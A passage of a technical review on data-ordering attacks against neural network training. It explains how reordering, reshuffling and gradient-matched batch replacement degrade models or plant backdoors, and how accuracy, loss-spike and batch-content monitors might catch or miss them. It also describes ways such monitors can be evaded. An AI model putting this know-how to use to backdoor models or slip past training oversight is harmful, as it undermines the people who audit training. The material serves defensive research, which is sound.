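# Detecting tampering with the order of training data: accuracy monitoring, batch statistics and the limits of logs

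## What is an order attack, and what traces could it leave?

A neural network learns from examples, which training normally feeds it in small groups and in random order. An order attack changes when, or in which group, the examples reach the network, but leaves the examples themselves unchanged. Most other training-time attacks poison the data by adding false examples to the training set or altering pictures and labels already in it. Comparing the training set with a clean copy can expose poisoning but not an order attack, because an order attack leaves every file the same. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) introduced this class of attack. It reported that an attacker who controls only the order could slow training down, spoil the model, or plant a backdoor, meaning a hidden response to some trigger in the input.

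### How training consumes its data

A network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. The gradient of the loss measures how steeply the loss rises as each parameter increases, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over the whole training set before every step would be slow, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The program takes a batch of perhaps 32 or 256 examples, averages the gradient over that batch, moves the parameters a small step against it, and repeats with the next batch. The learning rate controls the size of the step. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, and at the start of each epoch the program usually shuffles the examples and divides them into new batches.

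"Stochastic" means random, and the method leans on that randomness heavily. Suppose the training set makes up N batches, and write g(1) to g(N) for their gradients at the current parameters. The true gradient, over all the data, is the average of these. If every batch has the same chance, 1/N, of coming next, then

expected gradient = (1/N)·g(1) + (1/N)·g(2) + … + (1/N)·g(N) = true gradient.

The gradient from a single batch may point well away from the true direction, but when batches are drawn at random, the errors have no consistent direction and tend to cancel over many steps. If an attacker chooses the batches, each one no longer has a 1/N chance of coming next. The expected step becomes a weighted average whose weights the attacker chooses, and the errors can point the same way for hundreds of steps. Shumailov and colleagues write that the randomness of batch order "is rarely tested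 or enforced" in practice.

The same researchers gave a simpler example on Light Blue Touchpaper, a Cambridge security blog. A company that wants a secretly sexist credit-scoring model could assemble data representative of the whole population, then start the training on ten rich men and ten poor women. Schneier (2022) repeated the example in *Manipulating Machine-Learning Systems through the Order of the Training Data*, and one reader asked what happens if an honest shuffle puts ten men first by chance. Detection during training depends on how unlikely such orders are in an honest shuffle. If rich men, poor men, rich women and poor women are equally common, the first twenty people will all be rich men or poor women in about one honest shuffle in a million.

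The credit scorer is a thought experiment. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried something close to it in *Let the Neurons Die*, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They picked 100 of the 60,000 training images and placed them ahead of the rest. After five epochs, accuracy on unseen digits was 95.04%, compared with 95.93% for ordinary training. They ran each condition only once, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

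### Where order enters the mathematics

Each example still takes part once per epoch, so it is fair to ask why the order does not simply wash out. Two batches, A and B, are enough to show why. Write η for the learning rate and H(B) for the curvature of batch B's loss, that is, the matrix that describes how B's gradient changes as the parameters move. Training on A first shifts the parameters by −η·g(A). At the new position B's gradient is no longer g(B) but approximately g(B) − η·H(B)·g(A). After both steps the parameters have moved by

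−η·[g(A) + g(B)] + η²·H(B)·g(A).

With B first, the last term becomes η²·H(A)·g(B), and the rest stays the same. For a whole epoch, Shumailov and colleagues use an expansion that they take from Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*:

total movement = −η·Σ g(j) + η²·Σ H(j)·g(k) + terms in η³ and higher powers,

where the second sum runs over all pairs in which batch k came before batch j. The first sum is the same for every order, because addition does not care about sequence. To first order, then, an epoch amounts to one large step on the full data, however the batches are arranged. Order makes its first appearance in the term with the square of the learning rate.

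In a made-up example, a single parameter θ starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. Batch A has gradient θ − 1 and batch B has gradient 3(θ + 1). Training on A then B leaves θ at −0.23, while B then A leaves it at −0.17. Computing both gradients at the starting value, which ignores order, gives −0.20. Halving the learning rate halves this order-independent change to −0.10, but cuts the gap between the two orders to a quarter, from 0.06 to 0.015.

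The gap also depends on how much the batches differ. If A and B had equal gradients and equal curvature, swapping them would change nothing. Shumailov and colleagues quantify this in a simplified, one-dimensional case, where the batch gradients are random numbers with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the attacker sorts them from high to low. The earlier gradient in every pair is then the larger one. For normally distributed gradients, this raises its expected value from μ to about μ + 0.56σ, so the attacker's influence grows with σ. Averaging over a batch of 32 randomly chosen examples reduces σ to roughly a sixth of its value for single examples. An attacker who can only reorder such ready-made batches therefore has less influence than one who can decide which examples share a batch.

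The expansion shows where order enters the calculation, but it doesn't predict how much harm a given order will do. It requires the number of batches multiplied by the learning rate to be small, a condition Smith and colleagues call "an extreme approximation". One setting in the attack experiments used 50,000 images in batches of 32 at a learning rate of 0.1, which makes that product about 156.

*The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) measured the order-dependent part directly. In a small network that learned addition modulo 9,973, this part made up about 87% of each epoch's gradient by size, even under ordinary shuffling. Its direction changed from epoch to epoch, so it largely cancelled out. When LeDoux shuffled once and repeated that order every epoch, the network reached 99.5% accuracy on unseen sums, compared with 0.30% when the data was reshuffled each epoch. This is one toy task,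 and LeDoux grants that modular arithmetic makes almost any fixed order helpful. Still, a large order effect is not evidence of tampering, since honest training can have one too.

LeDoux also argues that the effect depends on the relation between successive batches, so monitoring single batches cannot detect it. That seems right for the repeated random order, because each batch taken alone looks like any other random batch. But the claim is too strong for the other order that worked, which sorted the sums by the remainder of their first number when divided by 99. In that order, nearly twelve batches in a row would share a single remainder, and a simple count of the batch contents would show it.

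### Three ways to disturb the order

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish batch reordering, batch reshuffling and batch replacement. The table shows each applied to six examples, a to f, in batches of two.

| Form | One epoch | Trace it could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Honest shuffle | (c f) (a d) (e b) | None |
| Batch reordering | (e b) (c f) (a d) | Only the sequence of batches |
| Batch reshuffling | (c a) (f e) (d b) | An unusual mix of examples within batches |
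| Batch replacement | (c f) (c d) (e f) | Repeats and gaps: c and f twice, a and b never |

Here and below, "reshuffling" means moving examples between batches. The algorithm published by Shumailov and colleagues pools all the examples, sorts them, and fills new batches from the sorted list. A diagram in the conference version also labels the operation "inter batch mixing". The paper's text, however, describes reshuffling as changing the order of data points inside batches. Taken literally, that would have almost no effect, because the gradient of a batch is a sum over its examples, and the order of a sum affects only rounding.

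To choose an order, the attacker ranks batches or single examples by their loss and applies one of four policies. With eight items whose losses run from 1 to 8, the published algorithm gives these sequences:

| Policy | Sequence of losses |
|---|---|
| Low to high | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 |
| High to low | 8 7 6 5 4 3 2 1 |
| Oscillating inwards | 8 1 7 2 6 3 5 4 |
| Oscillating outwards | 5 4 6 3 7 2 8 1 |

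The attacker uses loss as a proxy for the gradient because it is easier to compute and large errors usually come with large gradients. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for every model. Each policy creates a regular pattern across the epoch, either a steady slope or a zigzag, that a random shuffle would almost never produce. Reordering reduced the image models' accuracy somewhat, while reshuffling brought it close to the level of guessing.

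The attacker needs losses to rank the data, but an outsider cannot read them from the victim's model. The attacker therefore trains a surrogate, a second and usually smaller model, on the same batches the victim receives. During the first epoch, the attack code only collects data and passes it on unchanged. From the second epoch on, it ranks the data by the surrogate's loss and delivers it in the chosen order. The surrogate doesn't have to be a good model. In the experiments, LeNet-5, a small and old design, was the surrogate for the much larger ResNet-18.

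This method also leaves traces. The first epoch is untampered, so later epochs can look odd in comparison. In the basic form of batch reordering, the attacker reuses the batches from the first epoch, so the same 32 examples repeatedly appear together. Under normal shuffling of 50,000 examples, any two of them share a batch of 32 in a given epoch with a probability of about 0.06%, and a whole batch practically never recurs. An attacker can avoid this repetition by collecting fresh batches every epoch, but in the image experiments most of the damage then disappeared.

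To plant a backdoor, the attacker must also choose genuine examples that imitate a poisoned batch. This is possible because the update from a batch depends only on the average gradient, and quite different sets of examples can have nearly the same average. The attacker works out what gradient a poisoned batch would produce, for instance one with pictures that carry the trigger and a false label. The attacker then searches the genuine examples for a batch with a similar gradient, and the model trains on that batch instead. Its parameters move roughly as they would have under poisoning, although none of the pictures have been altered.

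This method works only if the genuine gradients vary in enough directions. In a small counterexample from Shumailov and colleagues, the second component of every available gradient is twice the first, so no selection will come arbitrarily close to a target whose two components are equal. Because the method selects some examples and skips others, it is a form of batch replacement. A count of how often the model used each example might reveal it, but the count would have to be exact if a long run contained only a few such batches.

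### Where the order can change, and who might change it

Several layers of software and hardware lie between the stored data and the model. PyTorch, a widely used library for training networks, is a good example. According to its documentation, *torch.utils.data* (2025), a component called the sampler produces the sequence of index numbers, and a random number generator, started from a seed, determines the shuffle. Worker processes then fetch the examples and load batches in advance. One setting lets batches arrive out of order, with a warning that this "can harm reproducibility" and may skew the data. For data that arrive as a stream, there is no sampler, and the user's own code determines the order.

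Shumailov and colleagues list the operating system, the disk, the sampling software, the distributed storage manager and the prefetching stage as places where attack code could sit, and note that different parties may control them. Li and colleagues suggest that the attacker could be a compromised training service or an insider who prepares the data. *Dropout Attacks* (2023), a study of tampering with another random step in training, names rogue employees, supply-chain attackers and cloud providers, and adds that a cloud provider could plausibly blame chance for the outcome. The last column below uses these suggestions to show who might control each place.

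| Place | What it does to the order | Who might control it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler and seed | Produces the shuffle | Anyone whose code the project accepts; a library's supplier |
| Data preparation or stream | Fixes the order before the shuffle, or in place of one | An insider; the source of the data |
| Storage manager and disk | Return the examples that the program requests | A storage or cloud provider; a hardware supplier |
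| Operating system | Handles file requests and decides which process runs when | A cloud operator; an intruder with administrator rights |
| Prefetching | Queues batches ahead of use | Whoever maintains the training pipeline |

Where the attack happens also determines which records are useful. In the published algorithm, the attack code requests each batch from the honest sampler, discards it, and gives the model a different one. A log written at the sampler would therefore show a correct shuffle that the model never received. Only a record made where data enter the model would reveal the substitution.

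### Could such an attacker not simply change the data?

In *Manipulating a machine-learning method by feeding it doctored training data*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2023) found the work interesting but doubted that leaving the data untouched was "such a big deal", since anyone able to modify the order should be able to change the data too. He compares this with a researcher who selects which data to publish, from which it is a short step to inventing the experiment.

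A commenter disagreed, giving the example of a proposed code change labelled "make training more reproducible" that adds a single line to set the seed. The change looks harmless, particularly in a large set of patches, and its author never touches the data. The commenter also mentioned an attacker who shares a cloud machine with the victim and interferes with the random number generator. The commenter argued that altered data leave obvious traces, but that a changed order is "nigh impossible to find in retrospect", even with extremely detailed logs. Someone replied by asking whether strange variation in accuracy from batch to batch would go unnoticed, since people routinely monitor it, and added that they could also compare simple statistics such as the mean pixel value within and between batches.

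Another commenter in the thread imagined a model that trains on a crawl of Wikipedia, where someone alters only the order in which the crawler visits the pages. Checks for missing or extra pages would both pass. But someone else thought that a random number generator with an unpredictable seed should be pretty hard to attack.

These are blog comments, and nobody in the exchange tested anything. The seed example shows that someone can control the order of the data without controlling the data itself, but not that choosing the seed could do much damage. A seed only selects one shuffle among many, and the commenter does not establish whether a search through seeds would find a harmful one.

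An earlier study, *Game of Threads* (Sanchez Vicarte, Schreiber and colleagues, 2020), gives firmer evidence on Gelman's question. It considers training inside a hardware enclave, which verifies the training set and shields it even from the operating system. The operating system still decides when each thread of the program runs, and this control is enough to attack asynchronous training, where several threads update one shared model without waiting for each other. One attack pauses a thread early in training, while the learning rate is high, and releases it near the end, so that an outdated and oversized update hits a nearly finished model. Attacks of this sort could reduce a trained model to its untrained accuracy. Another variant made the model give a label of the attacker's choice up to about 40% of the time, where about 10% would be normal. These attacks delay updates rather than rearrange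 examples, but they show that a system can protect its data well and still leave timing exposed.

The commenters disagreed about detection partly because they were talking about different stages. Someone monitoring a run sees each batch as it arrives, along with its loss and accuracy, and can judge whether honest shuffling would plausibly produce such a series. A suspicious series is reason enough to pause the job and inspect the machine. An auditor starts after the run has ended and works from the logs, the saved copies of the parameters and the finished model. The auditor can check the data against a clean copy, but there is no clean copy of the order unless someone fixed it in advance, because an honest shuffle could have produced any sequence. The log may also come from a system that the attacker controlled.

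## Does tracking accuracy batch by batch reveal it?

Most people who train networks already watch accuracy, so it would be the easiest detector to use. Shumailov and colleagues were testing attacks rather than detectors, but they reported training accuracy and held-out accuracy (accuracy on examples the model does not train on) for each attack. In their results, reshuffling usually severely reduces at least one of the two, reordering shows up only in held-out accuracy, and an order backdoor in image models barely changes either.

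### What the two numbers did under attack

The experiments trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 for 200, and a small text network on AGNews for 50. All three datasets are standard. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and AGNews contains news items labelled by topic. The table gives training accuracy, then held-out accuracy, in per cent, for batches of 32. The ranges cover the four sorting policies.

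| Condition | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest shuffle | 95.5 / 90.5 | 100.0 / 75.6 | 93.1 / 90.9 |
| Reordering | 99.4–99.6 / 78.2–79.7 | 100.0 / 51.5–54.0 | 94.0–96.3 / 90.4–91.8 |
| Reordering, batches redrawn each epoch | 95.1–96.6 / 89.4–90.3 | 99.8–99.9 / 72.4–74.9 | 93.0–97.0 / 90.1–91.0 |
| Reshuffling | 17.4–23.4 / 26.1–31.0 | 96.1–99.9 / 18.0–31.4 | 94.1–98.9 / 56.5–89.2 |

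Under the outward-oscillating policy, reshuffling left training accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 17.4% and held-out accuracy at 26.1%, an obvious failure. On CIFAR-100, the same policy left training accuracy at 99.8% while held-out accuracy fell to 18.0%, so someone watching only training accuracy would have seen no sign of a problem. This is probably because similar examples arrive together, so the network can get them right by adapting to whatever it has just seen. Shumailov and colleagues observed this in a two-parameter regression, which kept overfitting the current batch and never settled. But with batches of 128, two of the four policies pushed training accuracy on CIFAR-100 below 8%.

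Each reshuffling figure comes from the epoch with the lowest held-out loss. Shumailov and colleagues state that for reshuffling this was the first epoch, when the attack code was still collecting data. The 26.1% therefore describes an epoch before the attack. In almost all later epochs, the image models did little better than guessing, which means about 10% on CIFAR-10. The first-epoch explanation does not fit the CIFAR-100 row, because one honest epoch could hardly bring training accuracy to 99.8%. The two figures in that row may come from different epochs, so the contrast between them is less certain than it looks. On CIFAR-10, the clearest warning would have been accuracy starting to climb in the first epoch and collapsing in the second.

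When the CIFAR-10 training data was reordered, training accuracy rose to about 99.4% and training loss fell from 0.13 to about 0.02, while held-out accuracy dropped to about 79%. An alarm that responds only when training gets worse would not have gone off. On AGNews, reordering changed held-out accuracy by less than one percentage point in either direction, so there was almost no harm to detect.

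These are all single runs. Shumailov and colleagues put the standard deviation of held-out accuracy at 1 to 3 points for the image tasks and up to 15 for text. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, so up to 4.2 points for images and 21 for text. The 12-point loss on CIFAR-10 is large by comparison, and it is more convincing because all four policies produced it. The losses of 25 to 34 points on AGNews under three reshuffling policies are much less certain than their size suggests.

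### Was it the order that did the damage?

Basic reordering replays the first epoch's batches, so it also repeats their augmentations, the random crops and rotations that normally make each picture look slightly different every time. Shumailov and colleagues repeated the attack with batches and augmentations redrawn each epoch. The accuracy loss shrank from 11–12 points to 0.2–1.1 on CIFAR-10, and from 22–24 points to 0.7–3.2 on CIFAR-100.

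This suggests that repetition caused most of the damage and the order very little. Two other results fit this inference. A network that sees the same fixed pictures a hundred times can memorise them, which would explain why training accuracy went up. AGNews, which had no crops or rotations to freeze, lost no accuracy. Replaying the stored batches in a random order would settle the matter, but that experiment is missing. If held-out accuracy still fell to 79%, the sorting would have contributed nothing.

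A widening gap between training and held-out accuracy is a sign of memorisation, which has many innocent causes. Accidentally switching off augmentation, for example, would probably produce much the same curves.

Reshuffling kept more of its effect when the data were redrawn. Held-out accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at 35% or below, but the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-100 shrank from 44–58 points to 13–19.

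### Short attacks and backdoors

In another experiment, Shumailov and colleagues tampered with the order only in the tenth epoch and shuffled honestly before and after. Accuracy dropped sharply, most of all when each batch contained a single class. After low-to-high reordering in that epoch, the model was still about 3 points behind at epoch 100. Someone checking accuracy after every epoch would have noticed the sharper drops at once, but someone checking only the finished model would have found a 3-point shortfall, which is hard to tell from the normal variation between runs.

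The MNIST attack by Li and colleagues, which moved 100 of the 60,000 digits to the front, is harder to notice. The attacked run's accuracy trailed the honest run's by 0.90 points after the first epoch, 1.63 after the second and 0.89 after the fifth. But it rose every epoch, while the honest run's dipped slightly from the second to the third, so the attacked curve looks normal unless it is compared with the honest one. Even that comparison is weak evidence, because there was only one seeded run per condition. The final drop in accuracy also did not grow steadily with the number of ordered examples, since it was 0.54 points with 20 examples and 0.26 with 50. The attack is meant to push the network's units into a state where they output zero for every input, so Li and colleagues propose monitoring activations as well as auditing the order, but they tested neither.

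Accuracy monitoring fails most clearly against the order backdoor. Shumailov and colleagues trained a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs, then trained it on a few batches of genuine images whose combined gradient imitated that of a poisoned batch. When the attacker had full access to the model and batches held 32 images, adding a flag-like pattern to a picture produced the attacker's chosen label 91.0% of the time, compared with 10.9% after normal training. Held-out accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 79.6% after normal training, a gap about the size of the standard deviations reported with the two figures.

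When the attacker had only a surrogate model, the trigger worked less often, 56.3% of the time, but held-out accuracy was 80.2%, slightly above normal. Success also varied widely with the target label. A trigger of nine white lines, which altered the picture just as strongly, worked only 33.9% of the time even with full access. In the text model, a trigger of fifty commas worked 68.8% of the time, and held-out accuracy fell from 83.8% to 78.5%. The standard deviations for the text model were about one point or less, so a careful monitor might have caught the drop.

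Most of the image models learned the backdoor within three to five chosen batches. An epoch of CIFAR-10 has 1,563 batches of 32, so a few unusual ones barely change any average over the epoch. Splitting accuracy by class would not help much either, because the model behaves normally on clean pictures of every class. To reveal the backdoor, the test set would have to include pictures with the trigger, which the defender does not know.

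### How much do honest runs differ?

An alarm threshold has to allow for differences between runs without tampering, and the data order causes some of those differences. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured this effect in groups of five language models, each with 300 million parameters. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both the initial parameters and the order varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. *The FID Lottery* (2026) compared an image generator's scores on a standard measure of picture quality across seeds, and found that varying the order alone reproduced about half of the total spread.

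Some measures vary much more than others between training runs. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), benchmark accuracy differed greatly between seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters, even when the data order stayed fixed. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, was relatively stable. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) found a spread of 1.6 points on a grammar benchmark among just three runs of a model with 3 billion parameters. An alarm triggered by a one-point difference on that benchmark would often go off when no one had tampered with the data.

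A training run occasionally fails without any tampering. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examined a public set of models trained with different seeds. One of them, a 410-million-parameter model, had failed to learn. Without a record of the order of its training data, an investigator could not easily rule out sabotage in such a run.

Defenders also can't easily judge an order good or bad in itself. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) took the initial parameters and data orders of ten seeds and trained models with ninety new combinations of them. A seed's original performance barely predicted how well its order would do with other initial parameters (correlation 0.02). Each combination had only one run, but the result suggests that a defender cannot make a list of safe orders by testing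 them on a model with different initial parameters.

The spread in accuracy between honest runs is easy to underestimate. The three seeds in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) changed the initial parameters but were not passed to the code that shuffles the data, so all three runs used the same batch order. The paper's appendix describes the resulting spread as a lower bound. A threshold based on that spread could be too tight for honest runs whose batch order varies.

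### Loss spikes as false alarms

Teams that train large language models usually follow the training loss step by step, because measuring accuracy on benchmarks takes longer. The loss often jumps in honest runs. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, measures each jump against recent history:

z = (loss − rolling median) / (1.4826 × MAD),

where MAD is the median distance between recent losses and the rolling median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation. A spike begins when z exceeds 5. In one example the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, a z of about 15, and training continued unharmed. The largest model, with 375 billion parameters, had 376 spikes in a run of 450,000 steps, counting those on stretches of training that the team later discarded. In 40 cases the run went back beyond its latest checkpoint.

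Some of the smaller models in the family received exactly the same batches at every step. Two such models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, had 509 and 105 spikes. Another two, with 3.7 and 36 billion, had 226 and 33. The number of spikes alone is therefore weak evidence of the order of the data.

The batch on which a spike occurs does not fully explain it. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) linked many spikes to long repeated sequences in the text, but the same sequence could cause a spike in one order and none after reshuffling. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), skipping the batches with very high loss only postponed the trouble, which points to an unstable state of the model and optimizer. An incident in *K2-Horizon* looks similar. After the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18, the team resumed from a checkpoint shortly before the jump, and five of the six attempts that reached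 step 199,538 spiked there again. Going back about 3,500 steps got the run past that point.

Routine changes cause spikes too. *COPUS* (2026) attributes some of its spikes to increases in batch size, because the optimizer takes a few steps to adjust. It also reports that PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, had about 20 spikes, and that its trainers responded by going back roughly 100 steps and skipping the batch involved. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes skipping the affected update and mixing its data into later batches at random. An honest response to a spike can therefore change the data order, and an investigator who later compares the run with its planned order will find a mismatch.

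The timing of spikes is no more reliable. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that spikes were concentrated early in its training run, during which the learning rate fell. In the *K2-Horizon* runs that kept the learning rate at its peak, only 43% to 67% of spikes came in the first 40% of training. A late cluster of spikes that would look odd in the K2-V2 run would therefore be ordinary in these later runs.

Still, the loss curve can expose an unusual order. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose training samples were sorted by a hash, a number computed from the text, which placed duplicates at about the same position in each of 16 portions of the data. The loss then dipped 16 times in each training phase, at regular intervals. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) sorted examples by their influence on the model. The loss showed large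 upward spikes, probably because the batches became less varied. Larger spikes were not associated with worse benchmark results, so a spike can reflect a structured order that does no harm.

Other faults take longer to find. Marin, an open project, did not discover a faulty data shuffle in its 32-billion-parameter run until the cooldown, the final stage of training. The project had fixed an earlier instability in the loss separately, by changing the architecture.

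The automatic monitor in *K2-Horizon* is designed to limit false alarms by disregarding brief spikes. Every 30 minutes it checks the recent losses, and it rewinds the run only if ten consecutive steps all exceed 0.97 and at least one exceeds 1.2. It would miss reordering of the kind seen on CIFAR-10, where the training loss went down, and a backdoor that needs three to five batches would be over before ten steps had passed.

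Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, tested a more sensitive rule, based on how rough the loss curve is, on a small network learning modular addition. The rule warned of all 23 spikes in the test in advance, with 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 updates. At that rate, a run of 450,000 steps would produce about 110 false alarms. They did not test the rule on training data whose order had been tampered with.

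### Would accuracy by group show what the average hides?

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, tested a case similar to the sexist credit scorer. They trained small networks on census data to predict whether a Californian earned more than $50,000, and measured the gap in error rates between men and women. In 50 runs with the same data order but different initial parameters, this gap rose and fell almost in unison from epoch to epoch, with an average correlation of 0.94. In 50 runs with the same initial parameters but different data orders, the correlation was 0.04.

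The most recent batches mattered most, and an attacker can exploit that. Ganesh and colleagues trained finished models for one more epoch on the same people's data. They gave the later batches a chosen ratio of high-earning to low-earning women and put everyone else at the start. With one high earner to three low earners, the gap between men and women widened while overall performance held up. The gap widened even in models trained with methods meant to reduce bias. Only extreme ratios noticeably lowered overall accuracy.

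Measuring accuracy by group would reveal such a gap, but would not by itself show that anyone had caused it. The gap also swung widely between consecutive epochs of honest training, so an alarm that compared each epoch with the one before would go off constantly. The gap's distribution over 200 epochs of one run closely matched its distribution over 200 separate runs, with no significant difference (p = 0.71).

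It makes more sense to compare the final gap with the run's own history. If 200 earlier epochs were honest and the final one is too, the final gap will be the largest of all about once in 201 runs. An attacker who settles for a gap within the usual range would still pass. Because recent batches have a strong influence, the trainer can also run one more epoch with a trusted shuffle and see whether the gap returns to its usual range. Ganesh and colleagues found that models with very different histories ended up with similar gaps after one epoch in the same random order, so the extra epoch should remove most of the effect of earlier tampering.

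Measuring accuracy by group helps only if the test data include the kinds of examples on which accuracy changes. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), data order did not affect accuracy on test examples similar to the training data, but it did change accuracy on examples of a different kind. Testing only on held-out data that closely resemble the training set can miss such a change.

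### What to record, and how often

Accuracy on a single batch is noisy. If the model is right 90% of the time, the standard deviation of its accuracy on 32 random examples is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 32), or 5.3 percentage points. A drop of 12 points in one batch will therefore occur many times in an epoch without tampering. Averaging over 100 batches reduces the standard deviation to about 0.5 points, but may hide a backdoor that used only five of those batches. It is best to store the accuracy for every batch and calculate the averages afterwards.

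Accuracy and loss on a training batch also depend on both how good the model is and how hard the batch is. If an attacker sorts examples from easy to hard, the loss can rise through the epoch even if the model is not getting worse. Testing on a fixed held-out set removes that ambiguity, because the set's difficulty never changes. Scoring a fixed random sample of the training set at the same points is also useful, since a high score there and a low score on held-out data suggest memorisation.

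| Measurement | When to take it | What it may show |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and accuracy on each incoming batch | Every step | Sudden collapse, regular dips, steady trends within an epoch |
| Accuracy on a fixed sample of training data | With each held-out test | Memorisation |
| Overall held-out accuracy or loss | At least once per epoch; at every checkpoint in a long run | Reordering, reshuffling, a short attack soon after it happens |
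| Held-out accuracy per class and per group | Every epoch, and for any checkpoint that may be released | Harm that the average hides |

Testing a small model once per epoch adds little computation. Computing gradients takes roughly twice as much computation as computing predictions, so scoring 10,000 held-out pictures adds about 7% to an epoch of 50,000. Large language models may be trained on most of their text only once, so testing once per epoch is far too rare, and they should be tested at each checkpoint instead. The *K2-Horizon* runs used a checkpoint interval of 250 steps. A small fixed sample could be tested that often, and the full set less often.

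Accuracy for a single class needs a wider margin than accuracy for the whole test set. CIFAR-100 has 100 test pictures in each class, so at 75% accuracy the standard deviation for one class is 4.3 points, compared with 0.4 for the whole test set. Checking 100 classes after each of 200 epochs also means 20,000 checks, so an alarm set at three standard deviations below normal would go off about 27 times by chance. Requiring a class to stay low for several epochs removes many of these false alarms, but it also delays the response to an attack that lasts only one epoch.

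Separate code should load the held-out data, because an attacker who controls the training data loader could otherwise interfere with the test too. The log should also include every measurement. In the reshuffling experiments on CIFAR-10, the best epoch was the one before the attack began, so a log of only the best result would have left out the collapse.

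## What do statistics of each batch's contents reveal?

A batch's contents are simpler to judge than its accuracy or loss because they don't depend on how well training is going. Anyone who has the training set can calculate, for example, how many cats to expect in a batch after an honest shuffle. A commenter in *Manipulating a machine-learning method by feeding it doctored training data* proposed comparing mean pixel values, which they expected to "stay relatively constant" between batches. The amount these values should vary can also be calculated.

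| Statistic of one batch | Tampering that could disturb it | Honest cause to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples per class | Filling batches from one class | Sampling that deliberately balances the classes |
| Mean pixel value | Sorting by brightness, or by anything related to it | Random changes of brightness during augmentation |
| Mean text length | Sorting by length | Grouping texts of similar length to avoid padding |
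| Share from each source | Moving a source earlier or later | A planned change of mixture |
| Mean loss under a fixed reference model | Sorting by difficulty | A curriculum that starts with easy examples |

A fixed reference model is a separate network whose weights don't change during the run. Each example's loss under this model stays the same, so the trainer can calculate all the losses once and look them up afterwards.

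### What an honest shuffle predicts

Suppose that some quantity has variance σ² across a training set of n examples, and that the loader draws a batch of B without replacement, so no example can come up twice. Each draw has variance σ². Any two draws have a small negative covariance, −σ²/(n−1), because a high value that has already come up can't come up again. Adding B variances and B(B−1) covariances, then dividing by B², gives

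variance of the batch mean = (σ²/B) · (n−B)/(n−1).

The first factor is the variance for independent draws. The second is 0.997 for CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, so it barely changes the variance. With 1,000 examples and batches of 500, it halves the variance, and a threshold that ignored it would be too loose.

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures in each of ten classes. A randomly drawn batch of 128 should contain 12.8 pictures of any given class on average, with a standard deviation of √(128 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.997), or about 3.4. A batch made up of a single class has 128, which is 34 standard deviations above the average. For a single-class batch of 32, the difference is 17 standard deviations. Single-class batches were the most damaging in the one-epoch attack by Shumailov and colleagues, and a simple check of the labels would have exposed them.

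### Sorting raises the variance between batches

When all batches are the same size, the total variance splits into two parts:

σ² = variance of the batch means + average variance inside the batches.

In an honest shuffle, the variance of the batch means is only about 1/B of the total variance σ², where B is the batch size. Sorting puts near-identical values in the same batch, so the variance within each batch almost vanishes and the variance of the batch means rises about B-fold, to nearly σ².

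If eight examples have losses from 1 to 8, the variance of the losses is 5.25, and the formula gives a variance of 2.25 for the mean of an honest batch of two. Sorting the examples produces the batches (1 2) (3 4) (5 6) (7 8), whose means have a variance of 5, about 2.2 times as much. The oscillating policies produce the same four batches in a different sequence, because the published algorithm fills each batch from one end of the sorted list before switching to the other end. A check on the variance between batches therefore works equally well against all four policies.

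Losses tend to be skewed, with many near zero and a few very large, so it is safer to replace each loss by its rank among the 50,000 examples. If the attacker sorts by exactly this ranking and batches hold 128 examples, about 330 of the 390 full batches in an epoch have a mean rank more than three standard deviations from the expected value, compared with about one in an untampered epoch.

The defender will rarely know the attacker's exact sorting key. Let ρ be the correlation between the key and the defender's statistic, and suppose the relation is roughly linear. The part of the statistic that follows the key contributes ρ²σ² to the variance of the batch means, and the rest contributes (1−ρ²)σ²/B as usual. Compared with an honest shuffle, the variance grows by a factor of

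1 + (B−1)ρ².

At ρ = 0.1 and B = 128, this factor is 2.3. An honest epoch of 390 batches gives an estimate of the variance to within about 7%, so even this weak correlation would be easy to detect. The smallest detectable correlation is about 0.04. At ρ = 0 the factor is 1, and the statistic can't reveal the sorting. For example, if bright and dark pictures were equally hard, mean brightness would look normal even under a perfect sort by loss.

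A reference model's losses should reveal reordering better than brightness does. The attack by Shumailov and colleagues works even when it sorts data by a small surrogate model's losses, which suggests that different networks largely agree on which examples are hard. That agreement also helps the defender, but it may weaken once the attack has ruined both the surrogate and the target, since a ruined network's losses are a poor measure of difficulty. Even then, a network that mostly predicts one class gives low losses to examples of that class, so sorting by those losses would probably skew the class counts within batches instead.

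### Reordering leaves the contents alone

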